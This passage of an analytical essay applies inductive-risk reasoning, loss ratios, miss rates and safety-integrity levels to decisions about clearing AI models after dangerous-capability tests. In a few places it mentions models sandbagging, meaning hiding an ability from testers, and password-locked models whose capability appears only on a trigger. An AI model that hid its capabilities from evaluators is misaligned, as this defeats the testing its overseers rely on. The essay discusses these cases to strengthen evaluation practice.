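In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that every scientist has to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, because evidence never completely verifies one. How much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. An inspector who concludes that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than one who concludes that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain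 reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

A developer that accepts a 5% error rate in tests for biological weapons because 5% is normal is still making a judgement about the harm, even if not deliberately. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual error rates of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, which had simply become customary.

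Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus might be good enough for a vet treating pet monkeys but not for a doctor treating children. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for anyone with less at stake.

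Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view.

Jeffrey's advice suits capability claims, because several people may use the same claim to make different decisions. A 3% chance that a model can carry out the attack might be low enough to offer the model to 100 vetted customers but too high to publish its weights. Rudner is still right about the testers, who choose how many weeks to spend on the scaffold and whether a half-finished attack counts as a success. Those choices affect the miss rate before anyone calculates a probability. Testers should therefore report a probability and explain these choices, and executives should state how bad they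 think each kind of mistake would be.

### From two costs to a miss rate

The loss ratio, L, is the cost of wrongly clearing a dangerous model divided by the cost of wrongly restricting a harmless one. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, given all the evidence. If we count a needless restriction as one unit of cost, clearing the model costs p × L on average and restricting it costs 1 − p. Clearing is at least as good when p × L ≤ 1 − p, which we can rearrange as

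p / (1 − p) ≤ 1 / L

The left side is the odds that the model is above the threshold. Kaur derives the same rule. If a wrong clearance is 100 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should clear the model only if the odds are 1 to 100 or lower, a probability of about 1%. A developer that cleared its model at a 12% chance, or odds of about 1 to 7, would be acting as if a wrong clearance were at most about seven times as bad as a needless restriction.

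The rule also shows how good the testing has to be. After a null result from a procedure with no false alarms, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the miss rate, m. The developer can clear the model if

m ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

A developer that starts with a 20% probability has prior odds of 1 to 4, so the miss rate must be at most 4/L. The last column shows how many positive controls the procedure would have to detect, without missing any, to show this with 95% confidence.

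| Loss ratio | Highest acceptable probability that the model is above the threshold | Highest acceptable miss rate | Positive controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 40% | 6 |
| 100 | 1% | 4% | 74 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 748 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 7,488 |

Every tenfold rise in the loss ratio therefore requires about ten times as many controls. The 95% is a convention that makes the requirement stricter than the loss ratio alone does. A developer that started by treating every miss rate as equally likely, then averaged over the rates that remained plausible, would need only 23 controls for a loss ratio of 100 and 2,498 for a ratio of 10,000. But the higher ratio would still be out of reach, because nobody has thousands of independent models that can carry out a catastrophic attack.

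More attempts won't solve it either. The team described earlier had a 10% chance of having built a useless scaffold, so its miss rate was 10.5% after 100 attempts and still 10% after a million. From a 20% prior, its null result supports a loss ratio of 38 after 100 attempts and 40 after a million. Sandbagging also limits the ratio. If one capable model in 50 successfully hides its ability, even perfect elicitation of the rest can't support a ratio above 200 from the same prior.

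Two independent tests would help much more. If each missed 2% of capable models, both would miss only 0.04%, and 149 controls would be enough to support the 2% figure for each test. But this works only if the tests don't tend to miss the same models, and the developer would need thousands of controls to rule out a small overlap directly.

For the most severe harms, a developer can't justify clearing a model based on null results unless it already had good reason to think the capability unlikely or has another way to limit the harm from a mistake.

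### From a missed threshold to a catastrophe

It is easy to set the loss ratio too high by using the full cost of the catastrophe. A wrongly cleared model does no catastrophic damage unless someone tries to misuse it, gets past the remaining safeguards and succeeds. The cost of wrongly clearing it is the cost of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that all this happens. (Strictly, only the extra probability counts, because a restricted model could cause harm too.)

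Suppose a catastrophic cyberattack would cost $100 billion and needlessly restricting the model would cost $50 million. If the model is dangerous and the developer clears it, there is a 20% chance that a serious attacker tries to use it, a 25% chance that the attacker gets past the developer's monitoring, and a 20% chance that the attack then succeeds. Together these give a 1% chance of catastrophe, so a wrong clearance costs $1 billion on average. The loss ratio is therefore 20, whereas it would be 2,000 if every wrong clearance led to catastrophe.

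| Situation | Chance of catastrophe after a wrong clearance | Loss ratio | Highest acceptable miss rate | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1% | 20 | 20% | 14 |
| Serious attackers are five times rarer | 0.2% | 4 | 100% | None |
| The developer publishes the weights, so its monitoring is useless | 4% | 80 | 5% | 59 |
| Every wrong clearance leads to catastrophe | 100% | 2,000 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

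We should be suspicious of the "none" in the table. If attackers were rare enough, the developer could clear its model without testing it, because the 20% prior would already satisfy the rule. The conclusion would then depend entirely on an estimate of how many people want to carry out such attacks, and that estimate is no easier to check than the model's ability. Safeguards can also work less well than expected, as when Anthropic discovered the eleven-month gap in its biological filters.

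In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a novice who learned from a model how to make a biological weapon might pose little risk if the necessary materials were impossible to get. They still set a conservative threshold, because nobody has reliable estimates of how often such attempts would fail. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's guardrails, since users can get round virtually all of them.

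### Twenty releases

The chance of wrongly clearing at least one dangerous model grows with the number of releases. If each of 20 releases independently has a 1% chance of being a dangerous model that the developer has cleared, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. To keep that chance to 1%, the developer would have to reduce the chance per release to about 0.05%.

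This 18% is the chance that at least one dangerous model is wrongly cleared, not the chance of a catastrophe. If a wrongly cleared model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of one over 20 releases is about 0.2%. Mistakes probably aren't independent across releases, because a developer that keeps using the same weak scaffold may keep making the same mistake. This makes it more likely that there are no mistakes, but also more likely that there are several if there are any. The 20 releases could also come from five companies with four models each, and each company might consider its own 1% chance of error per model reasonable.

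The number of releases doesn't necessarily change the confidence required for each one. If the developer only wants to minimise expected loss, and losses add up across releases, 20 releases bring 20 times the expected harm but also 20 times the benefit, so the same loss ratio applies to each. The number matters if someone has set a limit on the total risk, because each release can then use only part of that limit.

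### Four ways to set the standard

Suppose a developer estimates, after testing, that there is a 1% chance that its model is above the threshold. The evidence is poor, and reasonable estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. The costs are the same as before, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if it wrongly clears the model. Whether it should clear the model depends on how it sets the standard:

| Approach | What the developer compares | Decision |
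|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | An average loss of $10 million from clearing with $49.5 million from restricting | Clear |
| Fixed cap | A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe with this release's share of the cap, 1 in 200,000 | Restrict |
| Precaution | The costs of clearing and restricting if the worst reasonable estimate, 10%, is right | Restrict |
| Relative risk | The model with an equally capable one that a rival already sells | Clear |

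If developers weigh each harm by its probability, the confidence they need rises in proportion to the harm's severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that few regulators had set their limits through systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators were an exception. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit society expects in return for the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. Applying this method to AI would miss many scientific advances that aren't reflected in revenue. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, but they also say that whether the alternatives suit frontier AI is largely untested.

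A fixed cap limits the probability of a harm. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The cap in our example is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, shared equally among 20 releases. If a wrong clearance has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the developer can accept at most a 0.05% chance of being wrong about each model it clears. From a 20% prior, meeting that limit requires a miss rate of about 0.2% and roughly 1,500 controls, compared with 14 under the expected-cost rule.

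Regulators can also make a cap fall faster than the harm rises. The Dutch nuclear industry divides its limit by the square of the increase in deaths:

| Deaths in one accident | Dutch limit per year | Limit if it fell only in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

If our developer adopted the Dutch rule for a harm ten times as severe, it would need a miss rate 100 times lower and about 7,500 controls instead of 74. There is a reasonable case for this, since a society may find it much harder to recover from one disaster that kills 1,000 people than from 100 accidents that kill ten each. But regulators don't agree on how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion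 per year.

Koessler and colleagues want developers to use such limits, which they call risk thresholds, mainly to set their capability thresholds. A developer would first state how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. For example, it might estimate that a model adds a 1 in a million chance per year of a catastrophic attack if it can only get into the first machine on a network, 1 in 50,000 if it can complete an attack on an undefended network, and 1 in 2,000 if it can do so on a defended network. If its limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, it should set the capability threshold between the last two abilities.

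This would justify a capability threshold better than saying that the capability sounds dangerous. It would also let developers compare threats, so that they don't demand the same confidence for two capabilities when one could do 100 times as much harm. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely it was to do so. Ziosi and colleagues still describe this as a common weakness in 2026. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI also quantifies severe harm, but neither company says what probability of it would be acceptable.

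The main weakness of risk thresholds is that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities they depend on. Koessler and colleagues therefore say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that has to stay below a threshold also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. One remedy is to have separate groups estimate the risk at separate stages, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no group can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

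Precaution means giving uncertainty more weight when the harm is severe. Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. For example, a developer that plans to make a model's weights public might act when the model is halfway to the level of a human expert. They say a developer could compare the threshold with its average result or, more cautiously, with the upper end of the confidence interval. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend testing again with a larger sample. Our developer's 100 failures give an upper limit of 2.95% on the success rate. If the threshold were 2%, it would have to keep testing and would need 149 failures in total to bring the limit below 2%.

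Raman and colleagues don't want every detectable increase in risk to count as intolerable, because developers would then be better off not looking for increases. But they call intolerable risks "absolute" and say that no benefit could justify accepting them. This can't literally rule out every chance of disaster, since almost any release carries a tiny one. Someone still has to decide what chance is too high, and their examples of more precise thresholds leave the percentages as the placeholders x, y and z.

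A developer using relative risk considers only how much danger its model adds to what already exists. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, that a new system should be no riskier than the best existing ones. The principle makes more sense for trains than for AI models, because a new train often replaces an old one, while a new AI model usually adds to the models attackers can already use.

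If attackers can freely download an equally dangerous model, keeping another from them prevents little harm, so the loss ratio is lower. But two companies could each release a dangerous model and justify it by pointing to the other's. Each model alone would seem to add almost no harm, even though attackers would have had neither if both companies had held back.

The choice of baseline also matters. Ziosi and colleagues say the baselines in use include human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. They warn that total risk can grow unnoticed when the baseline keeps moving. If a developer allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, the twentieth will be almost seven times as risky as the model it started from. Raman and colleagues think this is especially unwise for models with public weights, which nobody can withdraw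 once the danger becomes clear.

A relative standard is defensible if the baseline stays fixed and the developer counts the risk from other models separately. But companies often use it in a way that can lower the required confidence as the danger rises.

### Can anyone put a price on the losses?

Jeffrey argues, in effect, that a developer can decide whether to clear a model without putting a price on thousands of deaths or on harm to future generations, which many people think is impossible. Multiplying every loss by the same number leaves the decision unchanged, so only the ratio between the loss from clearing a dangerous model and the loss from restricting a harmless one matters. To estimate this ratio, executives could ask how many harmless models they would be willing to restrict to avoid wrongly clearing one dangerous model. A rough answer can be enough. If they agree that the ratio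 is between 50 and 500, they should all clear a model when the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 1,000 and restrict it when the odds are 1 to 10.

Deciding whose losses count is harder. In the example with a $100 billion attack, suppose the company would pay for only $5 billion of the damage. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, its own average loss from a wrong clearance is $50 million, the same as the cost of a needless restriction. Its private loss ratio is therefore 1, and it would clear a model with a 50% chance of being dangerous. For society, the ratio is 20. This difference is a strong argument for letting regulators set the ratio or the cap, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds.

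### Whose prior should count?

The required miss rate also depends on what the developer believed before testing, and people disagree about that. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians of his time thought that in many cases nobody could justify any particular starting probability. With a loss ratio of 100, the disagreement matters a great deal:

| Probability before testing | Highest acceptable miss rate | Controls needed |
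|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 15 |
| 20% | 4% | 74 |
| 50% | 1% | 299 |
| 80% | 0.25% | 1,197 |

A developer can partly avoid this dispute by publishing its miss rate, so that readers can apply their own priors. It can also aim for a miss rate low enough to convince sceptics. With a miss rate of 1%, everyone whose prior was 50% or below should accept the conclusion. A very low prior is the most dangerous, because someone who starts at 0.9% could clear the model without any test. A developer that relies on one should record it before testing and support it with evidence, such as the results of a slightly weaker model.

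A developer can also use the minimax rule, which requires no prior, and choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. Consider a test with a 4% miss rate and no false alarms, and a loss ratio of 100. If the developer clears models after a null result, the worst case is that the model is dangerous, which gives an expected loss of 4% of 100, or 4 units. If it restricts every model, the worst case is one needless restriction, or 1 unit. Minimax therefore favours restricting every model until the miss rate falls to 1%, the same standard as for a developer who starts with a 50% probability that the model is dangerous.

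Jeffrey called minimax extremely pessimistic because people who use it act as if nature were trying to hurt them. He accepted that such caution is sometimes wise but said we have no account of when. It seems likely to be wise when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, especially since a sandbagging model, unlike nature, might really be working against its testers.

### Do extreme stakes forbid everything?

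If a mistake could kill billions of people, the loss ratio might be a billion or more, and the developer would need a level of confidence that is almost impossible to reach. Ord and colleagues showed why no argument is likely to be that reliable. The rule might therefore seem to forbid every release.

The required confidence should depend partly on the serious harm that restricting a model can also do, such as slowing medical research or weakening defences against attackers. Jeffrey reconstructs an argument by Socrates that it is worth searching for knowledge even if we will probably fail. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it is enough. By the same reasoning, a small chance of an enormous benefit can count in favour of release. Someone who would restrict a model because of a tiny chance of disaster should explain why a tiny chance of a great benefit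 doesn't justify releasing it.

The developer also has more than two options. Imagine that it still sees a 12% chance that its model is dangerous. Strict monitoring would cost $5 million and prevent 90% of the harm, while withholding the model would cost $2 billion in lost benefits. These are the average costs of each choice:

| Average harm if the model is dangerous and the developer releases it as it is | Release as it is | Release with monitoring | Withhold |
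|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $120 million | $17 million | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $120 billion | $12 billion | $2 billion |

Monitoring is the cheapest choice in the first two cases, and withholding is the cheapest in the third. Releasing the model as it is would be cheapest only if the average harm were below about $46 million. When safeguards are this cheap, the developer needs to be very sure the model lacks the capability before skipping them, but it loses little by using them if it can't be sure. A high loss ratio is much harder on the developer when the only alternative to release is to withhold a useful model.

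## What can safety-integrity levels contribute?

Engineers who design chemical plants, cars and aircraft also have to decide how reliable their safeguards must be, and their standards base the required reliability on the harm a failure could cause. The best-known scheme comes from IEC 61508, a standard the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in the late 1990s. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's safety regulator uses the standard to judge whether a company has reduced a risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

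IEC 61508 has four safety-integrity levels, or SILs. Each is a grade of required reliability for a safety function, which is an action that prevents a particular accident, such as closing a valve before a tank bursts. For a function that operates at most once a year, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. For one that operates more often or continuously, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. NTNU (2025), a Norwegian university, lists these bands:

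| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

### From a hazard to a level

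This example uses invented numbers and simplifies one about excess pressure in a vessel from the IEC's companion standard for process plants (IEC, 2003). A control fault sends the pressure in a chemical vessel dangerously high once every 10 years. A mechanical relief valve fails to release the pressure one time in 100, so the vessel would burst about once in 1,000 years. The company will tolerate one burst in 200,000 years, so it adds a trip, an automatic system that cuts off the feed when the pressure gets too high. The trip can fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed (1,000/200,000), which puts it in SIL 2.

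Without the relief valve, the trip would have to meet SIL 4, because it could fail in no more than 1 emergency out of 20,000. The required level therefore depends on the other protection as well as on the harm. The calculation also assumes that the valve and the trip fail independently. If deposits block their shared pipe in 1 emergency out of 1,000, the vessel will burst about once in 10,000 years however reliable the trip is, which is 20 times the rate the company would tolerate.

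Engineers can estimate the trip's reliability from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose it develops a hidden fault once per million hours on average, and they test it every year (8,760 hours) and repair any fault they find. A fault then stays hidden for half a year (4,380 hours) on average, so the probability that the trip fails when needed is about 4,380 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.44%, which meets the limit of 0.5%.

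But suppose the yearly test detects only 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the company replaces the trip after 20 years. The probability of failure then rises to about 1.3%, and the trip drops to SIL 1. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a workshop for engineers, covers both imperfect tests and shared causes of failure. Our AI developer has the same two problems when its tests miss abilities and its safeguards share weaknesses.

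### What a company has to do to reach a level

Hardware wears out at rates engineers can measure, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. Such a mistake causes a failure every time the same conditions recur. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, states that the probability of these failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it still allows a company to claim that it has met the target if it has met all of the standard's requirements.

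Many of those requirements concern how the company works. At every level, assessors look for basic evidence such as a reviewed and approved software development plan (61508 Association, 2023). Higher levels call for more demanding techniques and more independent assessors. In the 2010 edition, for example, the IEC strongly recommended specifying SIL 4 software with formal methods, which describe mathematically what a program must do, but made no recommendation for or against them at SIL 1. An independent colleague could assess a SIL 1 function, while SIL 4 required an independent organisation. Hardware at higher levels also generally needs more backup components or better fault detection.

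A SIL 3 claim about software therefore usually means that the company took the prescribed care, not that anyone measured a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A safety function's SIL comes with a reliability target, but the company doesn't have to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call an apparent oddity of the standard in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated it.

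### Cars and aircraft

The automotive standard, ISO 26262, has four levels, A to D. Engineers choose one by considering how badly a failure could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could stay in control. Steering that locks at motorway speed would get D, the highest level, or C if most drivers could recover from the fault. The second and third factors roughly correspond to how often attackers try to misuse an AI model and how often safeguards stop them, both of which also affect the loss ratio.

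Aviation regulators link severity directly to probability. A separate standard, DO-178C, gives software a level that determines how thoroughly developers must verify it:

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight-hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A |

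Regulators derived the last probability from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so they allowed each one a probability of 1 in a billion per flight-hour. They also ruled that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

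An AI developer could divide up a limit on catastrophic risk in the same way. But it would first have to list the ways its model could cause a catastrophe, and it can't list attacks nobody has thought of.

DO-178C doesn't assign failure probabilities to its software levels. Level A software has to pass the most thorough checks, but passing them doesn't show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

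### The target and the confidence in it

A reliability target and the confidence that a system meets it are separate choices. The trip's target is to fail at most 1 time in 200. By the same calculation as for failed cyberattacks, the company would need to see the trip work about 600 times in a row to show this with 95% confidence. One plant would take 6,000 years to have that many real emergencies, so the company would have to simulate them.

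IEC (2000) gives figures for existing software in an annex to the standard. These are the amounts of use without a failure that a company needs for each level:

| Level | Uses, 95% confidence | Uses, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million | 460 million |
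| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about one and a half times as much evidence, while moving up one SIL takes ten times as much. A developer that claims "99% confidence" without giving the failure rate therefore leaves out the part that is harder to support.

The annex uses the strict end of each band, while Ladkin and Littlewood use the lenient end and so require a tenth as many failure-free uses. A company that has seen 3,000 uses without a failure could therefore claim SIL 3 under their table but only SIL 2 under the annex. IEC is revising the annex for the third edition.

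A company can add up operating hours from several sites only if they all ran the same version of the software under similar conditions and had an effective system for reporting failures. Ladkin and Littlewood hear from assessors that many companies just add up the hours and declare their software good enough for a safety-integrity level. They describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system. The calculation requires future inputs to follow the same distribution as past ones, but the exact sequence and timing of inputs between switching such a system on and off will almost never recur. The client's record therefore does not statistically prove that the system is reliable enough.

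### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

The 3 billion hours needed for SIL 4 come to about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take 34 years, and the company would probably replace the software before then.

Ladkin and Littlewood cite two standard papers on this problem, both from 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could test software for long enough to establish the very low failure rates that aircraft need. Having several teams write separate versions and taking the majority output doesn't solve the problem, because the benefit depends on how rarely the versions fail together, and measuring that takes just as much testing. IEC (2000) also warns that separately written programs may all contain the same mistake if their specification was wrong.

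Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* shows that a clean record proves little by itself. If engineers know almost nothing about a system beforehand and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Similarly, if our developer starts by treating every attack success rate as equally likely and then sees 100 attacks fail, the probability that the next 100 will also fail is 101/201, or about 50%.

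Long tests can also miss conditions that matter later. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Nobody used that mode in normal operation, so the combination never appears in the operating record. If a new customer's equipment sometimes produces that combination, the software will fail there despite its perfect record. Testers could likewise miss a capability that a password-locked AI model shows only when the prompt contains the password.

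In another case, a developer had tried to keep its software from depending on GPS, and sincerely assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Ordinary testing would never have revealed this dependence.

### What engineers use instead

Engineers rely on both testing and their knowledge of how they built the system. They keep safety functions simple, separate them from other software, analyse the design, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They also add layers that work in different ways, such as the relief valve and the trip. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests.

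Even then, the IEC limits what a company may claim. In the draft third edition, the target for a single safety system can't be stricter than 1 failure in 100,000 uses, or 1 failure in a billion hours of continuous operation. The IEC considers these rates about the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood have studied how confident engineers need to be in claims like these. With David Wright, they published *Confidence: Its Role in Dependability Cases for Risk Assessment* in 2007, which combines a reliability target with the doubt about whether a system meets it. Suppose engineers believe, with probability 1 − x, that a system's probability of failure is at most y. In the worst case, it fails with probability y if they are right and always fails if they are wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

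(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If the engineers are 99% sure that the trip fails at most 1 time in 200, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1.5%, three times their limit. They could meet the limit by aiming for at most 1 failure in 1,000 uses, but they would have to be 99.6% sure of achieving it. If they were still only 99% sure, no target would bring the worst case below 1%.

This is pessimistic, because a trip that misses its target will usually still work most of the time. But like the formula of Ord and colleagues, it shows that doubt about a claim limits how small a risk the claim can establish.

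Littlewood and Wright also examined whether engineers should be more confident when a second kind of argument supports the first, such as mathematical verification alongside testing. In one idealised example, the second argument reduced the remaining doubt to a third. In others, a second argument that fully supported the claim made engineers less confident. This could happen, for example, if they saw no failures at all and began to suspect that their tests couldn't detect them. Our developer might reasonably have the same doubt about its practice network after 100 failed attacks.

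### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A safety-integrity level grades the reliability of a safety function, whereas a capability threshold describes a hazard. A company that learns its model can carry out a cyberattack is like one that learns a pressure vessel could explode. It knows that it needs protection, but not how reliable the protection must be.

Developers could apply SILs more naturally to their safeguards. Suppose a developer expects 20 serious attempts a year to misuse its model and would tolerate one success per century. The monitoring system that blocks these attempts could then miss at most 1 in 2,000 of them, which is in the SIL 3 band. But measured per hour, the same target is about 1.1 successes per million hours, which is only SIL 1. NTNU notes that the process-industry standard allows either measure for functions that operate this often and gives no guidance on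 which to use. An AI standard would have to specify one, because otherwise companies could pick whichever measure gave them the better-sounding level.

Capability testing can also act as a safety function. It is needed whenever a new model is dangerous, and it fails if it misses the danger, so its miss rate is its probability of failure when needed. The team that might have built a useless scaffold had a miss rate of 10.5%, which is too high even for SIL 1. A developer would need to detect 299 out of 299 positive controls to show that its procedure reached the lenient end of the SIL 2 band.

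For either use, developers lack most of what makes SILs workable in industry:

- **Failure records.** Manufacturers have watched large numbers of valves and sensors fail over many years. Developers have far fewer positive controls.
- **A stable design.** The IEC's annex counts past use only if the software version is identical. A developer that updates its model every few months would have to keep starting again.
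- **Predictable conditions.** A pressure trip has one job and a few inputs. A general-purpose model has to handle almost any request, and its users keep building new tools for it.
- **No opponent.** Pressure doesn't look for a weakness in the trip, but an attacker looks for requests that the monitor will miss. A miss rate measured on typical requests could therefore be far too low. The draft third edition requires companies to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but leaves detailed requirements to security standards.

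Standards bodies have begun to address AI, mainly as a component of machinery. ISO/IEC (2024) sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing safety standards and Class II with extra methods, but they have no adequate methods for Class III. Deep-learning models, including today's frontier models, are more likely to belong in Class II or III than in Class I. The IEC's 2025 draft covers Class I software, and Class II software with additional requirements, but not Class III software. It allows a SIL for the hardware that runs Class III software, but reliable hardware can still run a dangerous model. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development.

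### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) resemble SILs in name, but the company based them loosely on biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic hasn't given its ASL-3 safeguards a failure rate, such as the share of biological weapons requests that its filters may miss.

Without a failure rate, outsiders can check whether Anthropic installed the filters but not whether the filters work well enough given the danger. A limit on missed requests would also have made the eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' chats easier to assess, because Anthropic could have calculated how much of the limit the gap used up.

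Biosafety levels may still be the better template for now. A laboratory can require sealed cabinets and protective suits without estimating how often a microbe would escape, and AI developers have little data for comparable estimates. But if AI Safety Levels follow that template, Anthropic can't use them as evidence that the remaining risk is below any particular figure.

### Should there be an AI equivalent?

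Feakins and colleagues think the developers' existing levels could be a starting point. Engineers who use SILs first assess a risk, then set a target level, and then work out how much they need to reduce the risk and how to do it. Feakins and colleagues suggest industry standards for the separate hazards within each AI level, which they think could clarify what developers do and what they measure.

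A standard would also define how much evidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues explain that in other industries a company can support a claimed probability indirectly, by following a standard that links certain work to that probability. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves when to stop testing, usually while preparing to release a product.

This is a good argument for a shared standard, but a weaker one for copying SILs in full. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about SILs, three of which seem especially relevant to AI.

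Critics object that there is little evidence linking the prescribed methods to the promised reliability. The IEC chooses the methods for each level based on industry experience and judgement, but that doesn't establish that SIL 3 software fails a tenth as often as SIL 2 software. AI developers have much less experience, so any probability they attached to their methods would be closer to a guess.

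The level can also depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Our pressure trip needed SIL 2 if the company counted on the relief valve and SIL 4 if it didn't. An AI developer could similarly lower its required level by assuming that attackers are rare or that its other safeguards work well.

People also tend to treat the level as a property of a product, as Felix Redmill warned in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). A sensor sold as "SIL 3" can be part of a function that reaches only SIL 1, for example because the valve it controls is unreliable. Under the IEC's draft, companies can apply the standard to a component without getting a final SIL for it. Similarly, a model released "under ASL-3" isn't necessarily safe for every use.

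The limit on claims may be the most useful part to adopt. An AI standard could bar developers from assuming a miss rate below, say, 10% until they had demonstrated a lower rate with positive controls. A 10% miss rate is too high for the most severe harms, so developers would need better evidence or safeguards for those.

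## What should a claim state, and what follows when the required confidence is out of reach?

Nobody outside a company can enforce a limit on assumed miss rates unless the company publishes its counts, and most companies publish very few. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents showed how strongly results were correlated within groups of similar trials, so readers couldn't work out how many independent trials any figure was based on.

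In October 2026, Singh published an audit of a different kind of statement, that a bad outcome never or almost never happened, covering one claim from each developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave counts. The last column below rests on the generous assumption that each set is a random sample of similar runs or challenges.

| Model | Reported result | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
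| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs at one task succeeded | 26% of runs |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges solved, with 30 tries at each | 53% of similar challenges |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved, with 5 to 30 tries at each | 21% of similar challenges |

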